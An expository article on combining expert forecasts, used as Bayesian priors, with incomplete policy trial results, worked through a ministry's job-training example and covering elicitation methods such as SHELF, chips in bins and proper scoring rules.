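# Expert forecasts as priors for judging a policy trial with incomplete results

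## The decision, the prior and the kinds of incomplete result

A policy trial is an experiment on a programme that a government or charity might adopt. The organisers hold a lottery among people, firms or villages, offer the programme to the winners, withhold it from the rest (the control group), and compare how the two groups fare. The decision-maker is the person or body that then adopts or rejects the programme. Trials often produce less evidence than planned, and the decision-maker usually has to act anyway. A record of what experts expected of the programme before anyone saw the results can help. Statisticians express such expectations as a prior distribution. Medical statisticians have collected experts' opinions for this purpose since the 1980s, and economists began more recently.

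Suppose a labour ministry has tested a job-training scheme and must now extend it to the whole country or drop it. A year after the training, the employment rate is 2 percentage points higher in the training group than in the control group, which is less than the 3 points the scheme needs to break even. The trial was smaller than the ministry wanted, so this estimate could easily be wrong by several points. Before the trial, the ministry asked a panel of labour economists to forecast the effect, and their forecasts centred on 5 points, which is above break-even.

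### What the trial measures

The treatment effect is the average change in an outcome that a programme causes, compared with the control condition. We cannot observe it directly because the same person cannot be both trained and untrained. The usual estimate is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. A different lottery would have produced a somewhat different estimate by putting different people in each group, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true effect. *Estimating the Value of Evidence-Based Decision Making* (Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for large groups, which divides the variance of the outcome in each group by the number of people in that group, adds the two results and takes the square root.

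The standard error for the training scheme is 3 points, which corresponds to roughly 550 people per group if about half of each group is in work. Halving it would take four times as many people. An estimate falls within two standard errors of the true effect about 95% of the time, so an estimated gain of 2 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

### Five ways for results to be incomplete

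Trial results can be incomplete in several ways, and more than one can apply to the same trial. In the list below, an arm is one of the groups in a trial, each with its own version of the programme.

- An arm not run: the ministry planned to test training with a wage subsidy as well, and the money for the subsidy never arrived.
- A result not reported: the evaluators measured both employment and earnings, and published only employment.
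- Participants lost: a fifth of the control group moved away or stopped answering the survey.
- A trial unfinished: the US National Institutes of Health ended grants for 383 of the 11,008 clinical trials it was funding between late February and mid-August 2025, according to Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025).
- A sample too small: a management programme in India had a pilot of 28 plants.

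Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2023) list the Indian pilot in *Bayesian Impact Evaluation with Informative Priors*, their study of a Colombian export programme. They explain that such samples are small because intensive help for firms is expensive, so governments try it on a few dozen or a few hundred firms. The estimate can then be large enough to justify the spending but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

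Small pilots also mislead people who use them to plan the next trial. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, imagine a medical pilot with 100 patients in each group, where 94% of treated patients and 90% of control patients survive. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the true effect is 1 point, a researcher who plans the main trial around the pilot's estimate will recruit a sixteenth of the patients needed.

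A small sample is in one respect the most benign gap. The estimate is noisy, but chance is as likely to have pushed it up as down, and the standard error gives a fair idea of how far. Lost participants are worse, since the people who vanish may differ from those who stay, and no standard error covers that. With an unreported result, the trouble is that somebody may have chosen to leave it out. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, point out that the decision-maker often cannot distinguish a result that the analyst is hiding from an experiment that never took place, which gives the analyst "plausible deniability". (The analyst, here and below, is the person who runs the trial and chooses which results to report.)

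### Null hypothesis, size and power

The standard way to judge a trial is a significance test, which rejects a null hypothesis, usually that the treatment effect is zero, if the estimate is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The size of the test is the probability that it rejects the null when the null is true, conventionally 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null when the effect has a particular nonzero value. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) describes the usual practice in medicine, in which planners name an effect they hope to detect and recruit enough patients for a power of, say, 90%.

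For the training scheme, a one-sided 5% test for gains rejects the null when the estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 4.9 points. The ministry's estimate of 2 points is well below that threshold, but the failure to reject is weak evidence against the scheme. If the true effect were 3 points, enough to cover the cost, the test would reject only 26% of the time. The ministry would have needed more than eight times as many people for 90% power against an effect of that size.

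The test also uses a null hypothesis of zero effect, while the ministry's budget decision depends on whether the effect exceeds 3. Changing the null to 3 does not help much. *Informing specific decisions with rigorous evidence* (Fischer and Stein, 2021) describes a minister who will expand a school-feeding programme only if it raises children's height-for-age score by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Unless the sample is huge, a test will reject an effect of 0.2 only when the estimate is far above 0.2, so the minister would turn down many programmes that meet the target.

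### Combining the forecasts with the trial

A prior is a probability distribution for the treatment effect before anyone sees the trial's results. Suppose the ministry has summarised its experts' forecasts as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 4. Deriving those two numbers from the forecasts is a separate problem. Under this prior, there is about a two-in-three chance that the effect lies between 1 and 9 points, and a one-in-ten chance that the scheme reduces employment. The posterior is the distribution for the effect after combining the prior with the data.

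Write $\tau$ for the treatment effect, $\mu$ and $\gamma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the prior, $y$ for the trial's estimate and $\sigma$ for its standard error. By Bayes' theorem the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate $y$ if the effect were $\tau$. When both are normal, the product is proportional to

$$\exp\left\{-\frac{(\tau-\mu)^2}{2\gamma^2}-\frac{(y-\tau)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right\}.$$

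Multiply out the squares and drop every term without $\tau$ in it, since those only rescale the curve. The exponent becomes

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)\tau^2-2\left(\frac{\mu}{\gamma^2}+\frac{y}{\sigma^2}\right)\tau\right],$$

which is the exponent of another normal distribution, with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\mu/\gamma^2+y/\sigma^2}{1/\gamma^2+1/\sigma^2},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1/\gamma^2+1/\sigma^2}.$$

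In statistics, precision is one divided by the variance. The posterior mean is an average of the forecast and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, and the posterior's precision is the sum of those two precisions.

In the ministry's case, the prior has a precision of 1/16 and the trial 1/9, so their shares of the total precision are 0.36 and 0.64. The posterior mean is 0.36 × 5 + 0.64 × 2 = 3.08 points. The posterior variance is 5.76, so the standard deviation is 2.4, compared with 4 for the prior and 3 for the trial. The chance that the effect exceeds the break-even value of 3 is about 51%, compared with 69% from the prior alone.

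Spiegelhalter and colleagues express the same rule in terms of sample size, which makes the weight of opinion easier to judge. They treat a prior as the result of an imaginary earlier trial and ask how large that trial would have been. The ministry's prior is equivalent to a trial 9/16 the size of the real one, with a little over 300 people per group, that found an effect of 5 points. If that seems like too much weight to give a panel of economists, the prior's standard deviation of 4 is too small.

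Leaving the experts out amounts to using a flat prior, which treats every possible effect as equally likely. With this prior, the chance of breaking even is 37%. According to a post on the World Bank blog Development Impact, standard estimation in effect does this, although past projects, local knowledge and economic theory all bear on a programme's likely effect. Spiegelhalter and colleagues call the flat prior in some ways the most unrealistic of all, but accept that it is useful as a baseline.

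Whether a probability of 51% is enough to go ahead depends on the decision rule. Abadie and colleagues consider a decision-maker who cares only about the expected payoff and adopts a policy whenever the posterior mean exceeds the cost. Here it does so by 0.08 points, so under that rule the ministry should go ahead. The minister in Fischer and Stein's example wants more than a 70% chance that the effect is above the threshold. In their simulated data, the chance of any positive effect is 97% but the chance of clearing the threshold is only 33%, so they would advise against expansion. The training scheme, at 51%, also fails that standard. The choice between the two rules depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the ministry could reverse it. Both rules use the whole posterior. Abadie and colleagues find that common rules based on statistical significance can waste much of the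 value of the evidence, and in some cases do worse than adopting nothing.

The formula assumes that the estimate is centred on the true effect, so it suits a small sample well. It also covers an arm that never ran, though only trivially, because with no estimate the prior keeps all of the weight. The ministry then has only the forecasts and whatever it can infer from the other arms. When participants have dropped out or the analyst has withheld a result, putting the published number into the formula would give a posterior that is too narrow and possibly centred on the wrong value.

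### Two uses of a prior

The ministry's calculation uses the prior directly to update beliefs, so errors in the forecasts affect the answer. Each point of error in the prior mean shifts the posterior mean by 0.36 points.

A prior can also help to choose a test. Suppose a regulator or a journal editor insists on a test of size 5%, meaning one that rejects 5% of the time if the programme has no effect, whatever anyone believes about the programme. Many tests meet that requirement, and they differ in power. Say the training scheme will run in two cities, with a standard error of 3 points in each. The experts expect an effect of 5 points in the first city and 1 point in the second, with a standard deviation of 4 points for each and no correlation between the two. The analyst could run a 5% test on the first city alone, the second alone, or the average of both. The expected power of a test is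 its probability of rejecting, averaged over the experts' prior. It is just over 50% for the first city alone, about 44% for the average and 22% for the second city alone, so the analyst gets the highest expected power by testing only the first city.

If the experts have the cities backwards, the test will probably miss a real effect, but it will still not reject a true null more than 5% of the time. A bad prior therefore does less harm here than in direct updating. The answer is cruder, however, because the test only rejects or fails to reject the null and does not give a probability of breaking even.

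Kasy and Spiess work out this second use for trials in which some results may never appear. Expected power must then be averaged over both the possible effects and which results will be available, and the decision-maker guards against hidden results by assuming the worst about anything unreported. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, also show how forecasts, once corrected for their usual errors, can raise an experiment's power when used in its design.

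### Why ask outsiders

The analyst probably knows more about the programme than anyone, but has a stake in the result, which is a reason to get the prior from someone else. Kasy and Spiess give the examples of a researcher who wants to publish and a drug company that wants approval. In their model the analyst cannot falsify data but can leave some out. *Identification Design* (2025), another theoretical paper, also assumes that researchers have private incentives and may disclose selectively even when everything they disclose is accurate. An analyst who wrote the prior after seeing the estimate could adjust it, as well as choosing which data to report, until the programme passed. Collecting forecasts from outsiders before the results exist prevents this.

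This matters most when the prior feeds directly into the conclusion. If the decision-maker has fixed the size of the test and the analyst must choose the test before seeing any data, the worst an over-optimistic analyst can do is choose one with poor power. A pre-analysis plan states in advance which test the analyst will apply to which results. Kasy and Spiess see it as an advantage that such plans let the decision-maker draw on what the analyst knows.

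Outsiders have biases too. Gelman and colleagues warn that experts rely on a published literature that favours large effects, and on their own hopes for whatever is being studied. For the Colombian programme, Iacovone and colleagues asked academics, policymakers and the participating firms for forecasts, and the last two groups very likely wanted the programme to succeed. Asking them early prevents them from fitting their answers to the data, but it doesn't reduce their optimism.

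### From clinical trials to economic experiments

Doctors were the first experts asked for opinions to help judge a trial. In 1984 Freedman, Lowe and Macaskill described in *Stopping rules for clinical trials incorporating clinical opinion* how to ask the clinicians in a trial for a "range of equivalence", the differences between two treatments that would leave them with no clear preference. They built that range into a formal rule for ending the trial early.

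Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the full method to a British trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers. In March 1988, before any results were disclosed, interviewers questioned 10 clinicians and physicists who knew the treatment. On average, these experts wanted one-year survival to rise from 50% to 61.5% before they would recommend neutrons as routine treatment. They gave a 26% chance that neutrons were that good and a 28% chance that they were worse than ordinary radiotherapy. As a prior, their opinion counted as much as data from 48 deaths. When a monitoring committee reviewed the trial in 1990, 59 patients had died, and the death rate was higher among those who had received neutrons. Combining the prior with these results lowered the chance that neutrons met the experts' standard from 26% to 0.4%. The committee ratified the principal investigator's decision to stop admitting patients.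 A much more pessimistic prior, drawn from earlier trials, supported the same conclusion, so the choice of prior made little difference in this trial.

In other trials, experts disagreed widely. In a radiotherapy trial for head and neck cancer that Spiegelhalter and colleagues also describe, nine clinicians filled in a questionnaire about the likely benefit, and the ranges that two of them considered possible did not overlap. Vail, Hornbuckle and colleagues (2001), in *Prospective application of Bayesian monitoring and analysis*, decided against using clinicians' priors to monitor a large trial because opinions varied so much. Expert priors are attractive where patients are scarce. *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms* uses the example of a 70-patient trial in a childhood kidney disease, for which 17 physicians had drawn their expectations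 as histograms beforehand. In January 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis of trials that support a drug's approval.

Economists first collected forecasts of experiments to see how accurate they were. Iacovone and colleagues list studies from 2016 onwards in which researchers asked academics, officials or participants to predict an experiment's results and then checked their predictions. The predictions were rarely full probability distributions, and researchers did not use them in analysing the experiment. *Predict science to improve science* (2019), an article in the journal *Science*, argued for collecting forecasts systematically, partly as a remedy for the bias against null results. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where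 researchers post studies for others to forecast, reached its hundredth project in January 2025. By then it had gathered over 53,000 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed these forecasts and found that forecasters overestimate effects on average, but that the average forecast is still a good guide to which effects will be large.

Two recent papers use forecasts in the analysis itself. Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager (2025, *Econometrica*) combined priors they had collected for the Colombian programme with data on 200 firms to estimate the probability that the programme was worth its cost. Kasy and Spiess chose a statistical test using forecasts from 208 academics for an experiment, published in 2018, on what induces people to put effort into a button-pressing task. They present this as an illustration of their theory and are cautious about it, partly because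 the spread of forecasts across experts differs from the uncertainty of any one expert.

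## Asking experts to forecast a treatment effect

The ministry's prior had a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 4. Numbers like these come from questioning a panel of economists, which statisticians call elicitation. Most of it is careful survey work, and some details matter more than they seem to. In one experiment, doubling the range of an on-screen slider raised the average forecast by three-quarters.

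### Whom to ask, and how many

Well-informed experts without a stake in the programme can be hard to find. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017), in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, describe how the drug company GSK collected experts' priors for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. The obvious experts were often members of the project team, or doctors who badly wanted a treatment for their patients. GSK's statisticians let them take part, but recorded conflicts of interest, tried to include some people with no connection to the project, and told panels how often drugs at the same stage of development had succeeded. The ministry could likewise tell its experts the results of earlier training schemes.

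Some panels consist only of insiders. For SPEEDY, a trial that recruits patients through ambulance stations, the two experts were the trial's own co-leads, according to *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (2025). Their prior was used to choose a sample size, so too much optimism would have made the trial too small. The same prior would be hard to defend as a basis for judging the trial's result.

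Leaving out insiders may do little harm to accuracy, since DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field did not make forecasters more accurate. But Vivalt, one of the two economists who lead the Social Science Prediction Platform, said in a talk that policymakers expected more from programmes than researchers did, and that their expectations varied more. The ministry can still ask its own officials, but it should report their answers separately. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) point out in *Predicting Social Science Results*, a review of 104 papers that contain forecasts, that whoever commissions the forecasts can have motives too. A researcher who wants a result to look surprising benefits when the forecasts miss it.

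The right number of experts depends on how much each has to do. If each gives a single number in an online survey, 15 to 30 should be enough, as DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) concluded from a pilot in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*. If each must give a full probability distribution in a meeting, most published protocols recommend 4 to 10, because larger groups are difficult to manage. Adding experts makes the average forecast more stable but doesn't remove an error they all share, as when all the labour economists surveyed have read the same overoptimistic studies.

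### When to ask

Experts should answer before anyone has seen the results. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide* allows researchers to collect forecasts once they have a design, after the baseline survey, or even after the final survey if nobody has examined the results. Waiting lets the organisers tell the experts how the programme actually ran.

Many researchers collect forecasts too late. In an earlier version of their review, Evans and colleagues found that a large fraction had done so after seeing their own results. Effects also clustered more closely around zero in studies whose researchers had not registered their plans before seeing the results. The reviewers tentatively suggest that researchers with a null result seek forecasts, perhaps to show that the null is surprising, and that forecasters do not allow for this. If so, forecasts that would be reasonable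 for an ordinary programme are too high for the programmes researchers ask about.

The ministry has another reason to ask experts early, and to ask about every arm and every outcome, if the trial may end up incomplete. At the start nobody knows which arm will lose its funding or which result the evaluators will leave out. If the ministry waits until a gap appears, the gap itself could influence the forecasts. For example, experts who hear that the organisers abandoned the subsidy arm may reasonably suspect that it was going badly.

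The ministry also has to be able to prove when it asked for the forecasts. The platform keeps a dated record of when researchers received theirs. Vivalt points out that this lets researchers show they ran their analysis without having seen the forecasts. The *Journal of Development Economics*, which accepts some studies on their design before results exist, encourages their authors to post them on the platform before outcome data are available.

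### What to tell the experts

The platform's guide recommends describing the trial's participants, sample size, lottery, programme and timing in one or two pages, then explaining how the researchers will measure the outcome. The whole survey should take 10 to 15 minutes.

When a description is vague, experts can disagree because they are picturing different participants. In one GSK session, two experts expected patients to respond well to the standard treatment and two others expected almost no response. The first two worked in primary care and were picturing patients who had never had the treatment, while the other two worked in specialist centres, where they saw patients for whom it had already failed. Once the facilitator explained that the trial would enrol severe cases, the panel agreed on a single distribution. Labour economists could disagree for the same reason if some were thinking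 of recently redundant workers and others of the long-term unemployed.

Experts also need to know that the trial measures the effect of offering the training. If half of those who receive an offer never attend, the average effect is about half the effect on those who do. Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a reminder of this would make forecasts more cautious. They asked 280 academics and policy staff about a trial in Pakistan of recorded phone messages from provincial politicians to their constituents. Before forecasting the treatment effects, a random half predicted how many people would answer the phone. The other half made that prediction afterwards. The order made no significant difference to the forecast effects. When the researchers revealed that a pilot had found no effects, only respondents who did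 not claim expertise in the subject revised their forecasts as expected.

Supplying evidence does not guarantee that experts will use it. Clinical researchers usually give experts a dossier of earlier studies, but some worry that experts will rely on it too much, treating the exercise as an exam and trying to reproduce the dossier's numbers. Going through the dossier in a meeting lets the experts name missing studies. Dallow and colleagues add that experts often struggle with the phrase "true effect". Some give the effect they hope for, and others allow for chance variation in a small sample. GSK's facilitators told experts to imagine the result of an infinitely large trial.

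### Units and reference points

An expert can forecast a treatment effect in raw units, such as percentage points of employment, or in standard deviations of the outcome. If about half of the control group is employed, the standard deviation of employment is 50 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points is 0.1 standard deviations. Raw units are more familiar, but an index built from several survey questions has no natural unit.

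DellaVigna and colleagues tested whether such choices matter. They used three large field experiments with unknown results: home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, teacher training for entrepreneurship lessons in Rwanda, and transfers of cash, assets and nutritional support to poor households in Burkina Faso. They recruited forecasters from research organisations, an economics mailing list and Twitter, and 106 people made 772 forecasts. Each forecaster saw the mean and standard deviation of the outcome in a reference group. The researchers randomly varied the size of the effect in a worked example, the units, how forecasters entered their answers and, for those who used a slider, its range. The table gives the average forecast under each version, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the version did not affect forecasts.

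| Feature | One version | Other version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the worked example | 0.1 SD: 0.16 | 0.3 SD: 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Units | Raw: 0.16 | Standard deviations: 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Method of entry | Typed: 0.16 | Slider: 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Range of slider | ±0.5 SD: 0.12 | ±1 SD: 0.21 | below 0.005 |

The whole distribution of forecasts was higher with the wide slider than with the narrow one. The narrow slider's upper limit alone does not explain the difference, because only one person chose the maximum. Forecasters may have taken the range as a hint about plausible effects, or started from the ends of the scale and adjusted. Typed and slider answers appear to agree partly by accident, because the slider average combines the lower forecasts from the narrow slider with the higher ones from the wide slider.

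For the ministry's employment outcome, the gap of 0.09 standard deviations is 4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the effect at which the scheme breaks even. With a weight of 0.36 on the prior mean, the choice of slider would shift the posterior mean by 1.6 points. The other comparisons are reassuring but not very precise, since a change of 0.04 standard deviations from the worked example, or 2 points of employment, would still fit the data. Researchers who compare forecasts across studies should use the same slider range, though the pilot cannot show which range gave better forecasts. Typed answers avoid the problem, but they varied more (a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for sliders) and are open to typing errors.

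### A single number

The simplest question is "By how many percentage points will the offer of training raise employment after a year?" The answer is a point forecast. An expert can give one in seconds, so each expert can cover many arms and outcomes. The analyst can then calculate the panel's average forecast and its disagreement, meaning the variance of the point forecasts across experts.

A point forecast does not show how sure the expert is. In the 2020 pilot, 73 people forecast an average effect on HIV testing of 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.27. That narrow interval describes the average forecast, not the likely range of the effect. Ten economists might answer 5 points while each privately thinks anything from −5 to 15 is possible. The platform's guide suggests adding a question about confidence, answered on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely".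 The answers don't give a standard deviation, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Gelman and colleagues think experts are likely to exaggerate if asked directly for an average effect, so they would ask about individuals first. The expert starts with the effect on a person for whom the programme works as intended, say a 20-point rise in the chance of having a job. Effects on other participants might range from zero to 20, so the expert takes 10 as typical. The expert then estimates what share of people the programme will not affect at all; the default for direct interventions is half. The average effect in this example is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, a quarter of the initial figure. The defaults are rules of thumb, and the researchers have tried versions of the procedure on only three colleagues. All three liked the exercise, but one got an average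 he considered implausible and said he might have overestimated how many people would have the largest effect.

### Low, middle and high values

A facilitator can learn how uncertain an expert is by asking for quantiles. The facilitator first asks for the median, the value that the effect is equally likely to be above or below. The facilitator then asks the expert to suppose that the effect is below the median and to split that lower range into two equally likely parts. The point that divides them is the lower quartile. The same question about the range above the median gives the upper quartile.

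Suppose an economist gives 2, 4.5 and 7.5 points as the lower quartile, median and upper quartile. The quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so these answers imply a standard deviation of 5.5/1.35, or about 4.1. The median is slightly closer to the lower quartile, so the economist's forecast extends a little further above the median than below it. A normal distribution is symmetric and would not capture this difference.

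The method relies on experts understanding what a quartile is. In GSK's first sessions, some gave values that implied a U-shaped distribution, with the extremes more likely than the middle, and did not recognise it as their own opinion. Experts asked for a wider range, such as one with a 95% chance of containing the effect, tend to be overconfident and make it too narrow. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reports that as few as 65% of such ranges contained the true value. At that rate, if the ranges have the right centre and the errors are normal, the experts' standard deviations are less than half of what they should be, and a prior built from them has more than four times the precision it should.

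The facilitator can also reverse the question by naming values and asking for probabilities. The ministry's break-even value is 3 points, so the facilitator could ask, "What is the chance that the effect is below 3 points?" GSK used this format for group discussions.

### Chips in bins

In the format that GSK preferred for individual experts, the facilitator divides the possible effects into bins and gives the expert a fixed number of chips to place in them. With 20 chips, each one represents a 5% probability. The result is the expert's subjective distribution, one person's probabilities over the possible sizes of the effect. One of the ministry's economists might fill in the chart like this:

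| Effect on employment (points) | Chips | Probability | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | ●● | 0.10 | −1.5 |
| 0 to 3 | ●●●●● | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 6 | ●●●●●● | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 6 to 9 | ●●●● | 0.20 | 7.5 |
| 9 to 12 | ●● | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| 12 to 15 | ● | 0.05 | 13.5 |

For the mean, multiply each midpoint $m_j$ by its probability $p_j$ and add up the results:

$$\sum_j p_j m_j = -0.15+0.375+1.35+1.5+1.05+0.675 = 4.8 \text{ points}.$$

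To get the variance, we square each midpoint's distance from 4.8, multiply by its probability and add up the results. This gives 15.21, so the standard deviation is 3.9. This calculation assumes every chip sits at its bin's midpoint. Spreading the chips evenly across each bin adds a twelfth of the squared bin width, here 0.75, to the variance and raises the standard deviation to 4.0. The chart also shows directly that this economist gives the scheme a 65% chance of breaking even and a 10% chance of reducing employment.

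Experts find chips intuitive, but the facilitator chooses the bins, and that choice can influence the answer much as the slider's range did. People tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see, so a chart running from −15 to 30 would probably produce a wider distribution. An expert with twenty chips also cannot express a probability of 1%. Some experts build a symmetrical bell curve because they remember it from statistics courses, so GSK's training sessions included lopsided examples.

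A distribution with a single peak poorly represents the view of an expert who thinks that a programme may do nothing but is very unlikely to do harm. For such cases, GSK's statisticians asked experts for the chance of any benefit and the size of the benefit if there is one. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance of benefit and, if there is one, expects it to be 8 points with a standard deviation of 3. The overall mean is then 4.8 points and the standard deviation 4.6. A normal distribution with those values would include a 15% chance of harm, although the expert thinks harm is almost impossible.

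### Separate answers, consensus and test questions

Forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which is free to use, answer without seeing each other's forecasts. The platform's *FAQ* explains that participants in a prediction market, where people trade on an outcome, can see each other's best guesses, which could bias their own. A typical survey on the platform now gets about 50 responses, largely because members of a paid panel agree to answer most of the surveys.

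In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the organisers choose the experts, train them in probability and prepare the dossier. Each expert then gives a distribution without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator displays all the distributions, and the experts explain and discuss their reasons. The group then agrees on one distribution, which need not match any member's own opinion. It should represent what a rational independent observer would believe after listening to the discussion.

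The discussion can uncover things that a survey would miss. For a GSK trial in a rare disease, two outside physicians gave very different forecasts for the placebo group. One of them suspected that doctors would temporarily reduce patients' usual treatment so that they had enough flare-ups to qualify for the trial, which would then fill up with stable patients. The panel never agreed on this, so GSK kept two priors, one for each view, and rewrote the entry criteria to reduce the risk.

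When experts have to agree on an answer, a senior or forceful member can dominate the group. Falconer and colleagues also cite a comparison in which SHELF produced narrower distributions than combining the answers mathematically, possibly because of overconfidence. In the Delphi method, experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing summaries of the others' answers. In some versions they remain anonymous, which limits the influence of rank. Whichever method the ministry uses, it should keep the individual answers from the first round, because a consensus curve does not show how far apart the experts were.

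Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For the training scheme, the organisers might ask for the effects of unpublished trials in other countries. Each expert gives quantiles for the test questions as well as for the real one. An expert gets weight when the true answers fall inside the stated ranges about as often as they should and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Suppose two economists each give ten ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The first economist's ranges contain it nine times and the second's four times. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as the second only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the first gets nearly all the weight.

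This rewards performance instead of seniority, but good test questions are hard to write. They must be close enough to the real question that skill carries over, and experts must not be able to answer them from memory. In a new field there may be no suitable questions.

### Rewarding honest answers

Experts with a stake in a programme might skew their forecasts, and others might give them little thought. Organisers can pay for accuracy, but a badly designed payment creates new reasons to misreport. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives experts their highest expected reward when they report what they believe.

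For a point forecast, the organisers can pay a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared error. If an expert's beliefs about the effect have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is $(x-m)^2+v$, so the expert maximises the expected payment by reporting the mean. If the penalty is proportional to the absolute error instead, the best report is the median. The payment rule therefore determines which kind of "best guess" the expert should give.

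For a bin chart, let $q_j$ be the probability that the expert really gives to bin $j$ and $p_j$ the share of chips the expert puts there. If the effect turns out to be in bin $k$, the quadratic rule pays $2p_k-\sum_j p_j^2$, plus a constant to keep payments positive. The expected payment, leaving out the constant, is

$$2\sum_j q_jp_j-\sum_j p_j^2=\sum_j q_j^2-\sum_j (p_j-q_j)^2.$$

The expert controls only the last term, which is zero when every $p_j$ equals $q_j$ and lowers the payment otherwise. For the economist's chart above, reporting honestly gives an expected score of 0.215, while putting all 20 chips in the most likely bin gives −0.4.

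Payments in practice are often cruder. *Forecasting Training Survey* (Barker, Karger and colleagues, 2025) offers a fixed payment for a forecast within set bounds of the result, and a lottery picks the 5% of respondents who are eligible. The best answer under that rule is the centre of the most probable interval of that width, which can be far from the mean if the expert's distribution is skewed. Ahrenshop and colleagues paid only the top percentile of their forecasters, so an expert who mostly agreed with the others may have done better by exaggerating a small difference.

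Forecasts also have to be scored against a result, and a trial provides only an estimate of the true effect. An economist whose forecast of the true effect has a standard deviation of 4 should report a standard deviation of 5 for an estimate with a standard error of 3, because the variances add (16 + 9 = 25). The analyst then has to subtract the trial's variance to recover the prior. Missing results cause a worse problem. If the ministry pays experts only for forecasts of results that appear, and they suspect that evaluators publish only good news, they can expect to earn the most by forecasting the effect they would expect if the result were published, which is too high for a prior. The ministry can avoid this by basing payment on test questions or on results it is certain to receive.

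### Current practice in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used these methods for decades without settling on a standard. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications from three databases, dated 1996 to October 2024, that described in enough detail how researchers had obtained a prior from experts or proposed a way to do it. More than half used some version of SHELF. Chips in bins were common, and many researchers preferred to ask in person, in one case at a conference that all the experts were attending. Remote questionnaires were cheaper, but experts sometimes answered on the wrong scale when no statistician was there to help.

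Only 22 of the 41 publications reported training the experts, including 12 of the 14 on rare diseases but just 10 of the 27 on other conditions. To get a single prior, 17 publications combined the answers mathematically and 12 relied on group agreement. Few explained their choice of the number of experts. Most fitted a standard curve to the answers. SHELF recommends comparing several curves, but only one publication reported doing so. Statisticians therefore seem to follow the parts of SHELF that produce a prior more closely than the parts that would let a reader check it. That may change as drug companies respond to the FDA's draft guidance, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), which stresses transparent records of the procedure and tests of whether a trial's conclusions hold under other elicited priors.

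Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 social science papers, all of which collected individual answers and only 7 of which also ran prediction markets. Most forecasts were of treatment effects, which forecasters typed in or chose with sliders and buttons. Economists therefore tend to have many point forecasts but little information about each person's uncertainty, while medical statisticians have full distributions from a handful of people.

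### Several arms

The trial's result for training alone is evidence about the wage-subsidy arm, which never ran, if the effects of the two arms are related. An expert's separate forecasts for the two arms do not show how closely the effects are related.

Dallow and colleagues handle a similar problem, the link between outcomes in the control group and the treated group, by asking a conditional question. Applied to the ministry's two arms, it would go as follows. An economist first gives a distribution for each arm, say a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 4 for training alone, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5 for training with the subsidy. The facilitator then says, "Suppose a very large trial showed that training alone raises employment by 9 points. What would you now expect with the subsidy?" If the economist answers 12, a 4-point rise in one effect has raised the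 other forecast by 4 points, a slope of 1. For two normal distributions,

$$\text{correlation}=\text{slope}\times\frac{\text{SD of the first effect}}{\text{SD of the second effect}}=1\times\frac{4}{5}=0.8.$$

The facilitator can check this by asking how uncertain the economist would still be about the subsidy arm if they knew the effect of training alone. A correlation of 0.8 implies a remaining standard deviation of $5\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=3$ points. If the economist says 5, the answers are inconsistent and the facilitator should go back over them.

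Asking about the parts may be easier. The economist forecasts the effect of training and, separately, the extra effect of the subsidy, say 3 points with a standard deviation of 3. If the economist considers the two unrelated, the combined effect has a variance of 16 + 9 = 25, and its correlation with the effect of training is again 0.8. For trials with several doses of a drug, GSK asked for the response at a few doses and fitted a curve through the answers, which links all the doses. This also takes fewer questions than asking about each pairwise correlation, since five arms have ten.

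With this correlation, the trial of training alone also updates the forecast for the arm that never ran. The results lowered the mean estimate for training from 5 points to 3.08, so the forecast for training with the subsidy falls by the same amount, from 8 to 6.08, and its standard deviation falls from 5 to about 3.8.

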